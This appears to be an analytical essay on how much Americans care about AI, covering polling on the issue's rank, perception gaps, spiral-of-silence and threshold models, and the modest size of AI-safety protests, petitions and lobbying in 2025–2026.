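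All of these questions treat AI and the cost of living as separate issues, but voters may not. Reason argues that people dislike data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, and that this anger adds to a more general anger about prices. A voter who blames a data center for her electricity bill has to choose which issue to name, and "cost of living" is the obvious choice. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to AI, could just as easily answer "jobs". Neither answer would be counted as concern about AI. But the overlap can also exaggerate concern about AI. If a voter objects to data centers only because of her bill, NBC's 56% includes her as someone who voted on "AI and data centers", whatever she thinks of AI.

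### Expecting extinction and ranking AI low

The best evidence for the apathy claim comes from The Argument's poll of registered voters, the one in which 27% called extinction because of AI likely. Only 6% listed AI among their two top issues. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of voters thought AI could cause extinction but did not rank it. If that quarter all belong to the 27%, the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

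| | AI in top two | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| All other voters | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity ranked it in their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding alone could produce a difference that small. Expecting extinction had little or no bearing on whether a voter considered AI a top issue.

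The poll's headline says these voters "don't care". A skeptic might say they never really expected extinction and answered "likely" because it was easy to say. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs prefer the explanation that a danger stays theoretical for people who see no sign of it in their own lives. They point out that voters in the poll generally rejected banning automation, except in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already made the most difference.

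Jain also compares AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The case shows that people may care about something for years without ranking it highly, as long as they don't expect to lose it. But Jain picked this one case with hindsight, so it can't show that AI will follow the same course. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make people rank AI higher.

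The poll does not show which explanation is right. A voter can reasonably put her rent first if she thinks extinction is likely in two hundred years, or if she expects it much sooner but does not think her vote for Congress could affect it. The question also covers only the top two issues, so it does not distinguish voters who rank AI third from those who rank it last. Still, it is fair to infer that the expectation of extinction does not determine most of these voters' politics, which makes the 27% weaker evidence of alarm than it first appears.

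### The 29th issue of 39

A long ranking is the best guide to where issues stand below the top few places. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck with polling up to March 2026, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues. It also shows that AI had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue. Blue Rose Research, the pollster David Shor's firm, used online panels. The firm also tests how much political messages help Democrats, and it urges politicians to treat AI as part of the affordability crisis.

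Someone who read only the press coverage might have thought AI ranked near the top. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. AI did rank above those issues, but they were all in the bottom ten. The article says that AI ranked 29th, but its subheading doesn't mention that 28 issues ranked higher.

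Gizmodo also wrote that AI had passed these issues in importance "for most voters", but a ranking of this kind does not show that, because it combines everyone's answers. Abortion could rank below AI overall and still be the only issue that several million people vote on at every election. Guns and abortion have been among the most powerful issues in American politics for decades, so a low rank is a poor guide to an issue's influence.

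Gas prices and child care also ranked below AI, although PBS News reports that by November most voters in the AP Voter Poll were concerned about gas prices.

Blue Rose Research got much higher numbers when it asked about specific worries. In March 2026, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. The survey also shows that a question's wording can influence the answer. When it asked about "you or someone in your family losing their job in the next year", 52% were concerned, but this rose to 56% when it added "because of artificial intelligence". Concern about losing a job for any reason should be at least as common as concern about losing one to AI, but mentioning AI seems to have made the loss easier to picture.

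### From 91% to 1%

The figures from the autumn of 2026 look contradictory until the questions are next to them:

| Share | What people said | Who answered | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | It is very or somewhat important to have guardrails for AI | Adults, Sept. 24–27 | Quinnipiac, in EconoTimes |
| 56% | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote | Voters, Nov. | NBC News exit poll, in Lundry |
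| About 40% | New AI laws should be a high priority for Congress | Registered voters, Oct. 8–12 | AP-NORC, in Sanders and Catalini |
| 35% | AI is among the most important issues for their vote | Adults, Oct. 8–12 | AP-NORC, in EconoTimes |
| 30% | Data center construction is extremely important to their vote | Registered voters, Oct. 1–19 | Gallup, in EconoTimes |
| About 25% | AI data centers were crucial to their vote | Voters, Oct. 19–Nov. 3 | AP Voter Poll, in Lundry |
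| 10% | Washington should prioritize data centers in 2027 | Registered voters, Oct. 29 | TrueDot.ai, in Lundry |
| 3% | AI data centers are the most important issue facing the country | Voters, Oct. | NBC News, in Reason |
| 1% | AI drove their vote | Voters, Nov. | Cygnal, in Mills |

A single set of unchanging opinions could produce numbers like these. Imagine an electorate of 100 people:

| Number of voters | What they think |
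|---|---|
| 1 | AI matters more than any other issue |
| 5 | AI comes second, after prices |
| 29 | AI is one of several important issues, but not in the top two |
| 56 | AI should have guardrails, but it is not one of the important issues |
| 9 | Guardrails are not important |

If a pollster asks these people whether guardrails are important, 91 say yes. If she asks which issues are among the most important for their vote, 35 include AI. Six of those 35 put it in their top two, the same share as in The Argument's poll from the start of the summer, and one of the six names it as the issue that decided their vote. The same people could give all four answers without changing their minds. Denise, the bookkeeper in Ohio, is one of the five who put AI in their top two but don't name it as the deciding issue, so the last question would not count her.

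This invented electorate shows only that the figures can all be true at once. TrueDot.ai provides real evidence that the questions affect the results, because its answers about data centers ranged from 57% to 3% within a single survey. The dates of the polls also support this explanation. If Americans had been losing interest in AI during the autumn, the later polls should have found lower numbers, but the exit poll's 56% came three weeks after AP-NORC's 35% and only days after TrueDot.ai's 3%.

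The exact gaps between the rows mean little, however, because the polls differ in more than question format. Some asked about AI, some about data centers and one about both, and a person can care about one and not the other. OpenAI paid for the TrueDot.ai survey and had an interest in the result. Some polls also sampled adults and others voters. Young adults are among the most negative about AI in Gallup's and Pew's surveys, but only about 1 in 10 midterm voters were under 30, according to WGAU's *How America voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), so polls of voters give them less weight than polls of adults do.

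### Low priority or indifference

About two-thirds of the adults in AP-NORC's October poll did not count AI among the most important issues for their vote. That is a fair starting point for the apathy claim, but leaving an issue out does not necessarily mean apathy, since 31% also left out health care and 36% left out a war that their country was fighting. Some people see no difference between the candidates on an issue, and others have already named three or four that worry them more.

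AI also faced unusually strong competition from other issues in 2026. Lundry notes that inflation had been the top issue in YouGov's tracking since 2022, and that on the eve of the election it led jobs and the economy by 19 points and immigration by 23. In Blue Rose Research's December 2025 survey, 61% of Americans said their lives had become less affordable over the past year, and only about half could usually buy the groceries they needed without worrying much about the cost. If a person in that position names prices instead of AI, her answer reflects her budget much more than her view of AI. As in Wlezien's model, AI could move up her list just because prices settled.

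Low salience does have political consequences. A member of Congress who ignores AI is likely to lose few votes directly over it, however many constituents tell pollsters that they want rules. People who say the public doesn't care are right that few Americans base their vote on AI, but Americans can still care whether it is regulated. In AP-NORC's poll, about twice as many people wanted Congress to give new AI laws a high priority as wanted it to prioritize the president's agenda.

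There are also signs that AI's salience was rising. The clearest is Blue Rose Research's finding that no issue had gained more over the year to early 2026, although an issue ranked near the bottom has plenty of room to climb, and the slides do not give the size of the gain. Reason argues that even the 3% in NBC's October poll was an increase, because nobody would have named data centers as the top issue in 2024. This inference is probably right, but it is not a measurement. The questions in the autumn polls varied too much to show whether the rise continued through the September warnings and the campaign.

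## Why a worried majority can stay quiet and look small

Denise, the bookkeeper in Ohio, wants the government to do more about AI, and so do roughly two-thirds of Americans. But neither she nor her colleagues have ever brought it up at work. If a pollster asked her how many of her colleagues agree with her, she would have little to go on except that nobody talks about it.

### Misjudging what other people think

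Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people hold a view but each thinks few others do. The psychologist Floyd Allport coined the term about a century ago. It can arise because people see only what others say and do, not what they think. If colleagues are all worried about AI but don't mention it, each may take the others' silence to mean that they aren't worried.

The perception gap measures the size of the mistake:

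perception gap = share who hold the view − share that people believe hold it

A positive gap means that the view is more common than people think. Much of the evidence comes from research on climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 US adults what percentage of Americans were worried about climate change and what percentage supported various policies. They compared the average guesses with national polls from the same year:

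| View | Actual share | Average guess | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about climate change | 66% | 43% | 23 points |
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | 30 points |
| Support the Green New Deal | 66% | 38% | 28 points |
| Support wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% | 37 points |

Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, depending on the question. Both Democrats and Republicans did so, and people were no better at judging their own state than the whole country. In a commentary on the study, *To create serious movement on climate change, we must dispel the myth of indifference*, Frantz (2022) uses "indifference" for what others call apathy.

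Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of those interviewed, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but interviewees guessed, on average, that 43% of people in their country would. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries.

Sparkman and colleagues suggest several causes. People partly project their own views onto others, so Republicans gave lower estimates than Democrats. Respondents who lived in conservative states or followed conservative news also made larger errors. And beliefs about public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, especially when opinion has changed but the law hasn't. This lag could well apply to AI in the United States, where worry jumped in 2023 and most people think the government has done too little since.

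Some of the measured gap may not be real. People's guesses tend to drift toward the middle, so they underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, though this can't explain why Americans put a two-thirds majority below 50%. Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey questions regardless of content, is harder to dismiss. If some of the 80% who support wind and solar power on public land were just being agreeable, a respondent who guessed 60% might have been closer to the truth than the poll. Sparkman and colleagues reply that they used the same policy descriptions as the polls, so wording that inflated support should also have inflated the guesses, but this holds only if people realize how readily others agree with things.

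People may also misreport their own behavior. The public broadcaster KQED reports that University of Chicago researchers suspect college students hide how much they use AI out of shame. If students understate their own use but estimate their classmates' use correctly, their answers will look like a perception gap even though nobody has misjudged anyone.

### Is there a perception gap on AI?

The claim that Americans who worry about AI underestimate how many others do too is an inference from other topics. Nobody appears to have measured this perception gap for worry about AI or support for regulating it.

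The closest study is Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), *Mapping and increasing Americans' actual and perceived support for initiatives protecting future generations*. In July 2024 they asked 1,000 US adults about 20 proposals for protecting future generations, and support ranged from 70% to 87%. A few weeks later they asked another 1,000 adults to guess those figures, and the average guesses were 28 to 46 points too low.

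None of the 20 proposals was about AI. Many were things that few people would object to, such as a tool for Congress to assess the long-term effects of laws, and the answer scale had no neutral option, so the real support may have been softer than it looked. A companion study, *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025), found a smaller error. On average, respondents said that elected officials should have about 16 future generations in mind when they make laws, and guessed that other people would say about 13.

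There is even some evidence that the gap on AI is in the opposite direction. In June 2026, psychologists published an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with 761 more, which found that people consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI and that this made them less inclined to adopt it themselves. If the same is true of the general public, people who dislike AI may seem more common than they are. The samples were small and the research was about adopting AI, and someone who likes using a chatbot may still want the government to regulate the company that makes it. But the findings are a good reason not to assume that the climate results apply to AI. Even on climate change, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* found that people both overestimate and underestimate public engagement in climate action.

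A pollster could test this directly and cheaply by asking a random half of a sample whether they want more regulation of AI and asking the other half to guess the result, perhaps with a small prize for accuracy.

It is less clear how much would change if people learned the true figure. Law, Gittle and colleagues showed some of the 796 participants in a later experiment how many Americans really supported ten of the proposals, and this raised their own support. In the data from Andre and colleagues, each extra point in a person's guess of how many others would contribute went with a 0.46-point increase in the chance that the person would too. If the guess caused the willingness, closing the whole 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points (26 × 0.46). But the willingness could just as well cause the guess, if generous people assume that others are generous. An experiment in 11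 countries, *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found that telling people about the real consensus on climate change had very little effect on what they were willing to do.

### The spiral of silence

In *The Spiral of Silence*, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann (1974) proposed that a misjudgment of this kind can reinforce itself. She argued that people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining support and keep quiet if their own seems to be losing it. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer, and more people stop voicing it. To test this, she had interviewers ask people to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who starts talking about a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in.

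Studies give the theory only weak support. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan (1997) combined 17 surveys and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between thinking that others agree with you and being willing to speak. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10. At that level, the perceived climate of opinion can account for about 1% (0.10 squared) of the differences in people's willingness to speak. The correlation was 0.34, which would account for about 12%, when people were talking to family, friends or neighbors about issues that touched their own lives.

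Fear of disagreement probably does little to keep strangers from discussing AI, but it may matter more at a family dinner. Prominent critics often use the word "doomer", and someone who expects to be called one has a reason to avoid the subject. In most cases, though, people are quiet about AI simply because other things are on their minds. Most Americans rank it well below prices as a concern.

### A few heavy posters

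Social media can distort impressions of public opinion much more than dinner conversation does, because some people post far more than others. Pew found that 10% of users wrote 97% of American adults' tweets about national politics in the year to June 2019. Roser says he turned to surveys because the online debate about AI is unrepresentative.

Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 hold a view strongly and each post about it 20 times a week, while the 90 who disagree each post once a week. The feed will contain 200 posts for the view and 90 against it, so a view that 10% of the group holds gets 69% of the posts.

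People don't seem to correct for this. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans thought 43% of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, when only about 3% had. They had apparently noticed how much abuse there was and assumed that a similar share of users had posted it.

This mechanism can make a common view look rare or a rare view look common, and the vocal minority claim is that the second has happened with AI. In the example, worry about AI will look more common than it is if the 10 heavy posters are worried about extinction, and less common if they are investors who think AI will cure every disease. A person who judges public opinion by the volume of posts can't tell which is happening.

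People who work in AI also get a skewed picture offline. Pew surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and 1,000 AI experts, and the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarized the results as showing that many beliefs common among the public were "virtually nonexistent in Silicon Valley". Eileen Yam of Pew told him she is glad when people are surprised by the gap between experts and the public on AI.

### What representatives hear

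Politicians also misjudge what voters think, though they have more reason than most people to know. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) reports surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which 3,765 American state legislators and candidates estimated their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians of both parties thought voters were considerably more conservative than they really were, and Republicans made larger errors. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2024) found the same bias among most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

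Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians misjudge the public partly because of who contacts them. In the years they studied, Republican citizens were especially likely to write to or call their legislators. Those who get in touch about any single issue are mostly people who care strongly about it, and they may not want what the majority wants.

In Navigator Research's October poll, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. In a district of 100,000 voters, that would be 66,000 supporters and 12,000 opponents. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 in 100 supporters writes to the district's representative and 1 in 10 opponents does, perhaps because many opponents work in the industry. The representative would then get 660 letters for more regulation and 1,200 against it, and could honestly conclude that the district opposes it by nearly two to one. If supporters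 were more likely to write than opponents, the representative would overestimate support instead.

Lobbying can have a similar effect. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional aides often misjudged opinion in their districts. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information made larger errors. Both sides of the AI debate have money for lobbying.

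No survey seems to have asked legislators to estimate what their voters think about AI. When researchers asked American local policymakers for their own opinions in 2022 and 2023, a majority favored government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Their answers don't show whether they thought voters agreed with them.

Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* says that expert opinion on AI makes headlines while the public's views get less attention. But legislators who do nothing about AI may understand the public's views and expect few people to base their votes on the issue.

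### How many others have to go first

Even if everyone knew what everyone else thought, they might not act. Many people will join a protest or sign a public letter only after a certain number of others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter called this number a person's threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

He imagined a crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else. The person with threshold 1 sees this and joins in. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

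If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other 99 people's thresholds stay the same, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Nobody has a threshold of 1 any more, and the two people with a threshold of 2 won't act until they see a second rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The two crowds are almost identical, but a reporter would describe the first as a furious mob and the second as a peaceful crowd with one troublemaker. In the same way, two countries could be equally worried about AI, yet one could have a mass movement and the other only a few campaigners. The size of a movement is therefore poor evidence of how many people share its concerns.

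Misperception can also stop the chain. Suppose everyone in the original crowd overlooks one person who is acting. The person with threshold 1 then sees nobody acting and doesn't join, so the riot ends after the first broken window, even though no one's threshold has changed.

Granovetter chose his numbers to make the point as sharply as possible, and most real crowds are less fragile. If five people, rather than one, had a threshold of 0, a single missing person further along would matter much less. Nobody has measured Americans' thresholds for acting on AI. But the model may explain why similar warnings can have such different results. After Coxon resigned, for example, his colleagues' public support may have made it easier for others to speak.

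### Why warnings of extinction may not move people

People might also stay quiet because the warnings put them off. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three features of human psychology keep warnings about extinction from producing a movement. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public to demand action on AI risk.

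One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs, so they may dismiss a message like "everyone dies" soon after it catches their attention.

Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large something will get if it keeps doubling. If a quantity grows from 1 to 2 in its first year, a person who expects it to add 1 every year will predict 11 after ten years, but if it doubles every year, it will reach 1,024. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes forecasts of rapid AI progress, such as *AI 2027*, feel unrealistic to most readers.

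The third is a lack of personal relevance. People remember and respond to information better when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues took all three ideas from other research and did not test whether any of them affects how people respond to warnings about AI. The evidence for terror management theory is also weaker than they suggest. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings in multiple laboratories and failed under every condition.

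They did test which messages people said were most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The messages were drawn at random from 18, three on each of six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

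This is decent evidence that Americans find warnings about jobs and children more compelling than warnings about extinction. It is weaker evidence that people avoid thinking about death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they beat messages about inequality, which don't. Parents who worry about chatbots and suicide are thinking about death too. Personal relevance fits the results better, but so does the simpler idea that many people don't expect AI to cause extinction. The audience at the Harvard book talk did not recoil from the subject, though they had chosen to come.

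The test also has limits as a guide to building a movement. It ranked messages only against each other, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade, and participants didn't have to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This bears on the apathy claim because these people are worried about AI but don't see what it has to do with government.

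Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about jobs, children and relationships, and expect this to create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The advice goes well beyond their data. A voter who is angry about chatbots for children may be satisfied with a law on those chatbots and not care whether anyone tests the most powerful models.

### Resignation

Other people may stay quiet out of resignation. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a 2019 study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in which people in the United Kingdom felt powerless over the development of AI and thought that governments and companies controlled it. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents also saw AI as something that happens to them. In that survey, 42% thought that AI developers did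 not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

In 2026, the Digital Futures Institute at King's College London published a report on resistance to AI in Britain, which the institute's leader, Kate Devlin, discusses in *Down with AI doom* (2026). Of the people surveyed, 70% thought they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI. One respondent pointed out that a person can stop using AI and still be exposed to it. Devlin gives the examples of AI in workplaces and in phone software.

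The 70% is easy to overinterpret. Devlin does not explain how the institute chose its respondents, and people who answer a survey about resistance to AI may be unusually keen to resist it. People can also think AI is impossible to avoid and not mind, as most do with electricity. And people who think they can't avoid AI may still think they can influence the rules for it.

Still, Devlin says that powerlessness is feeding resentment of the big technology companies, and resentment is hard to reconcile with indifference. She also describes people who have not given up, including copyright holders who have joined lawsuits, protesters against data centers, and tens of thousands of people who have written to their members of Parliament about who gets access to private data. Some of them presumably felt powerless too before someone asked them to sign a letter or join a march.

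## What campaigners report from streets and legislatures

Campaigners get a friendlier reception than stories of ridicule suggest. Most strangers walk past them, and legislators usually hear them out. The harshest remarks come from commentators, in print and online.

### Handing out flyers

The *Flyering Guide* draws on the experience of volunteers for PauseAI, the group whose forum messages prompted LeCun's remark about radicals. In their experience, more people refuse a flyer than accept one, and some who refuse say they agree with the campaign. Even so, the vast majority of interactions are positive. The guide advises against opening with extinction, which can put people off, and against arguing with anyone who is worried about a different danger from AI.

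One volunteer, Nathan Metzger, describes himself in the guide as an introvert with high social anxiety. The thought of approaching strangers made him feel physically ill, but he picked a day and a place and went alone. After about an hour of good and bad encounters, he was no longer scared and had started to enjoy himself.

Nobody counts the people who walk past, so accounts like this can't show what share of the public responds well. The people who stop to talk are also a selected group, because volunteers skip anyone who is busy with a phone, and people who dislike the message can read the sign from a distance and keep away. Suppose a volunteer offers 300 flyers, 100 people take one, ten stop to talk and nine of the ten are friendly. She could honestly report that most people turned her down, or that nine in ten conversations went well. Refusing a flyer is weak evidence of someone's views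 on AI, since people refuse flyers on other subjects too. PauseAI also wrote the guide to encourage new volunteers, which gave it a reason to emphasize the good days.

Campaigners also differ from the people they approach. Laiba Rehman put her studies at the University of Leicester on hold to work on AI safety and has leafleted for PauseAI. She believes AI could cause human extinction within two years, and told Huck in *The people fighting back against an AI future* that she cries about it a few times a week. She probably feels a stranger's indifference more strongly than a pollster would.

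### Who turns out to protest

A San Francisco march by the group Stop the AI Race drew about 150 people, making it the largest American protest about AI safety up to then. One of the speakers describes the day in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. The few bystanders honked and cheered, and the only disruption the speaker mentions was a homeless man shouting at the start of the speech. Despite the work put into flyers and publicity, virtually everyone on the march seemed to have come because they knew someone else who was going.

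Afterward the marchers sat in Dolores Park among hundreds of people who hadn't marched. The speaker wondered how many of them would join next time, and compared the problem to getting an audience to dance when it already likes the music. The comparison assumes that the people in the park already agreed with the marchers, but nobody asked them. Honking is also a poor measure of support, because drivers who disagree usually just drive on. If people come mainly through friends, turnout depends much more on how many friends the campaigners have than on how many strangers agree with them.

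On September 17, 2026, nine days after Coxon's resignation, protesters marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and then to City Hall. They wanted officials there to declare an emergency over AI. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, put the crowd at about two dozen. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, relayed a mocking account by Leslie Eastman of the blog Legal Insurrection. Eastman called the marchers "a small but vocal contingent", compared their warnings to earlier "mass hysteria events" and suspected from their custom T-shirts that the movement was not grassroots. Eastman also quoted a newspaper report that contrasted the few dozen marchers with the 40,000 people at Dreamforce, a technology conference next door.

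Eastman was right that the contingent was small. But people go to Dreamforce for work, often at their employer's expense, so the presence of 40,000 attendees doesn't show that they opposed the marchers. In an AP-NORC poll that began a week later, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, so most people who shared the marchers' basic complaint had not joined the march.

Other protests that autumn were larger but still small. On October 20 the nonprofit Irreplaceable organized a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people at the San Francisco site. In November more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic as its shares began trading, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026).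 The protesters wanted a ban on AI that improves itself.

PauseAI's British branch has grown since its first protest, held in 2023 outside Google DeepMind's London office, where the branch's director, Joseph Miller, recalls that "there were just the two of us". *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days of Coxon's warning. On November 21, around 1,000 people attended what PauseAI called its largest rally so far, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two weeks later, hundreds marched through London with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK, which also object to the energy that data centers use.

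| Protest | Attendance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First PauseAI UK protest, London, 2023 | 2 | Foot |
| Stop the AI Race march, San Francisco | About 150 | *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
| March to City Hall, San Francisco, Sept. 17, 2026 | About two dozen | Torrez |
| Walkout, San Francisco site, Oct. 20, 2026 | About two dozen | KQED |
| Anthropic's stock market debut, Nov. 2026 | More than 100 | International Business Times UK |
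| PauseAI rally, Nov. 21, 2026 | About 1,000 | Mills |
| March Against The Machines, London, Dec. 5, 2026 | Hundreds | Mills |

### How small the movement is

These crowds are tiny compared with the number of people who say they are afraid of AI. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in Politico's September poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters said it was "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity. The two candidates got about 152 million votes in 2024, so 17% would be about 26 million people. If every site in the October walkout had drawn two dozen people, as San Francisco did, about 1,200 would have taken part, or roughly 1 for every 20,000 of those voters.

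Petitions attract more people than rallies because signing takes a minute. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. The statement gathered more than 100,000 signatures. PauseAI UK's tens of thousands of new supporters also far outnumber the 1,000 people at the November rally. This is evidence against apathy among the people who signed, since they responded once the news caught their attention and they had an easy way to do so. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, since even 100,000 people are a very small part of the public.

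The American campaign for a nuclear freeze, which also asked rivals to stop an arms race together, grew much faster than PauseAI. It began with a proposal that the researcher Randall Forsberg circulated in 1980, and on June 12, 1982, an estimated one million people demonstrated in New York against nuclear weapons. Three years after PauseAI began in 2023, its largest rally had been about a thousandth of that size. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the freeze campaign could call on churches and peace groups that had been organizing for decades, and the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But it shows that a movement against a danger that has not yet arrived can draw huge crowds within two years.

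Campaigners blame a lack of money for part of the difference. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that grassroots groups have received far less than other work on AI safety. Gates was appealing for donations, and most of the groups listed in the post wrote their own entries, which nobody checked. But if Gates is right, little of the billion dollars that Weiss-Blatt traced to a few rich donors has reached grassroots groups, and one would expect a campaign to fake a mass movement to fund them.

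### The hunger strikes

In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of AI companies. Guido Reichstadter, 45, camped outside Anthropic in San Francisco and called on its managers and staff to stop immediately. A post by midian182 on the technology site TechSpot, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, opened with "WTF?!" but explained the protesters' fears without mocking them.

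Michaël Trazzi began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet traveled from Amsterdam to join him on the third day. *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* reproduces Trazzi's demand, which was more modest than Reichstadter's. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing the most advanced models if all the other major AI companies agreed to stop too.

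Trazzi told Dazed that he got tired walking up the stairs but was "energised by the support". He fainted soon afterward and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Reichstadter and Sheremet carried on.

Some of the doubts came from people close to the cause. Mikhail Samin wrote a skeptical comment during the strike, and Trazzi replied that he was fairly confident it would do more good than harm. Months later, in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, Trazzi offered a 22-minute documentary as his best answer to Samin. The film is a good record of what he did, but because he made it himself, it is weak evidence that the strike worked. The support he felt was no doubt real, but it came from people who chose to approach him or write to him, and there is no record of what the employees who walked past in silence thought.

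A year later Anthropic's chief executive was urging a slowdown, so the strikers' concern was evidently one that an AI company could share. But so much had happened in between, including Coxon's resignation and the summer's security incidents, that little of this can be credited to the strikes.

### Briefing British lawmakers

The most detailed evidence from legislatures comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Roughly equal numbers came from the House of Commons, the House of Lords, and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most knew little about AI beyond occasional use of tools like ChatGPT, and they welcomed the chance to ask basic questions.

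García Martínez judges parliamentarians by what they do after a meeting rather than by how friendly they are, because they are usually too polite to tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. ControlAI asked those it met to sign a public statement on AI, and one in three did.

The statement opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign without personally expecting extinction, because the opening sentence only reports what others have said. Even so, when ControlAI first showed them the text, staffers and members of Parliament predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", and García Martínez sometimes believed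 them.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 directly to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff, and that the statement had more than 100 supporters. The first few supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues and each new signature took less work, as a threshold model would predict.

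The totals support this. One in three of the first 70 parliamentarians would be about 23 supporters. She then briefed about 56 more, but the statement gained at least 77 more names. Even if all 56 had signed, about 20 of the new supporters must have either declined at first or joined the campaign some other way. If only one in three of the 56 signed, as before, that number rises to nearly 60.

ControlAI's success rate among all lawmakers is much lower than one in three, because that fraction covers only those who agreed to a meeting. García Martínez began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI. She later contacted others without an introduction and followed up relentlessly, but the figure excludes those who never replied. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 125 signatories after sixteen months, about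 7% of the roughly 1,700 members of the five chambers. The assessment ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics and recommends giving it more money, though it was published on a forum sympathetic to that case.

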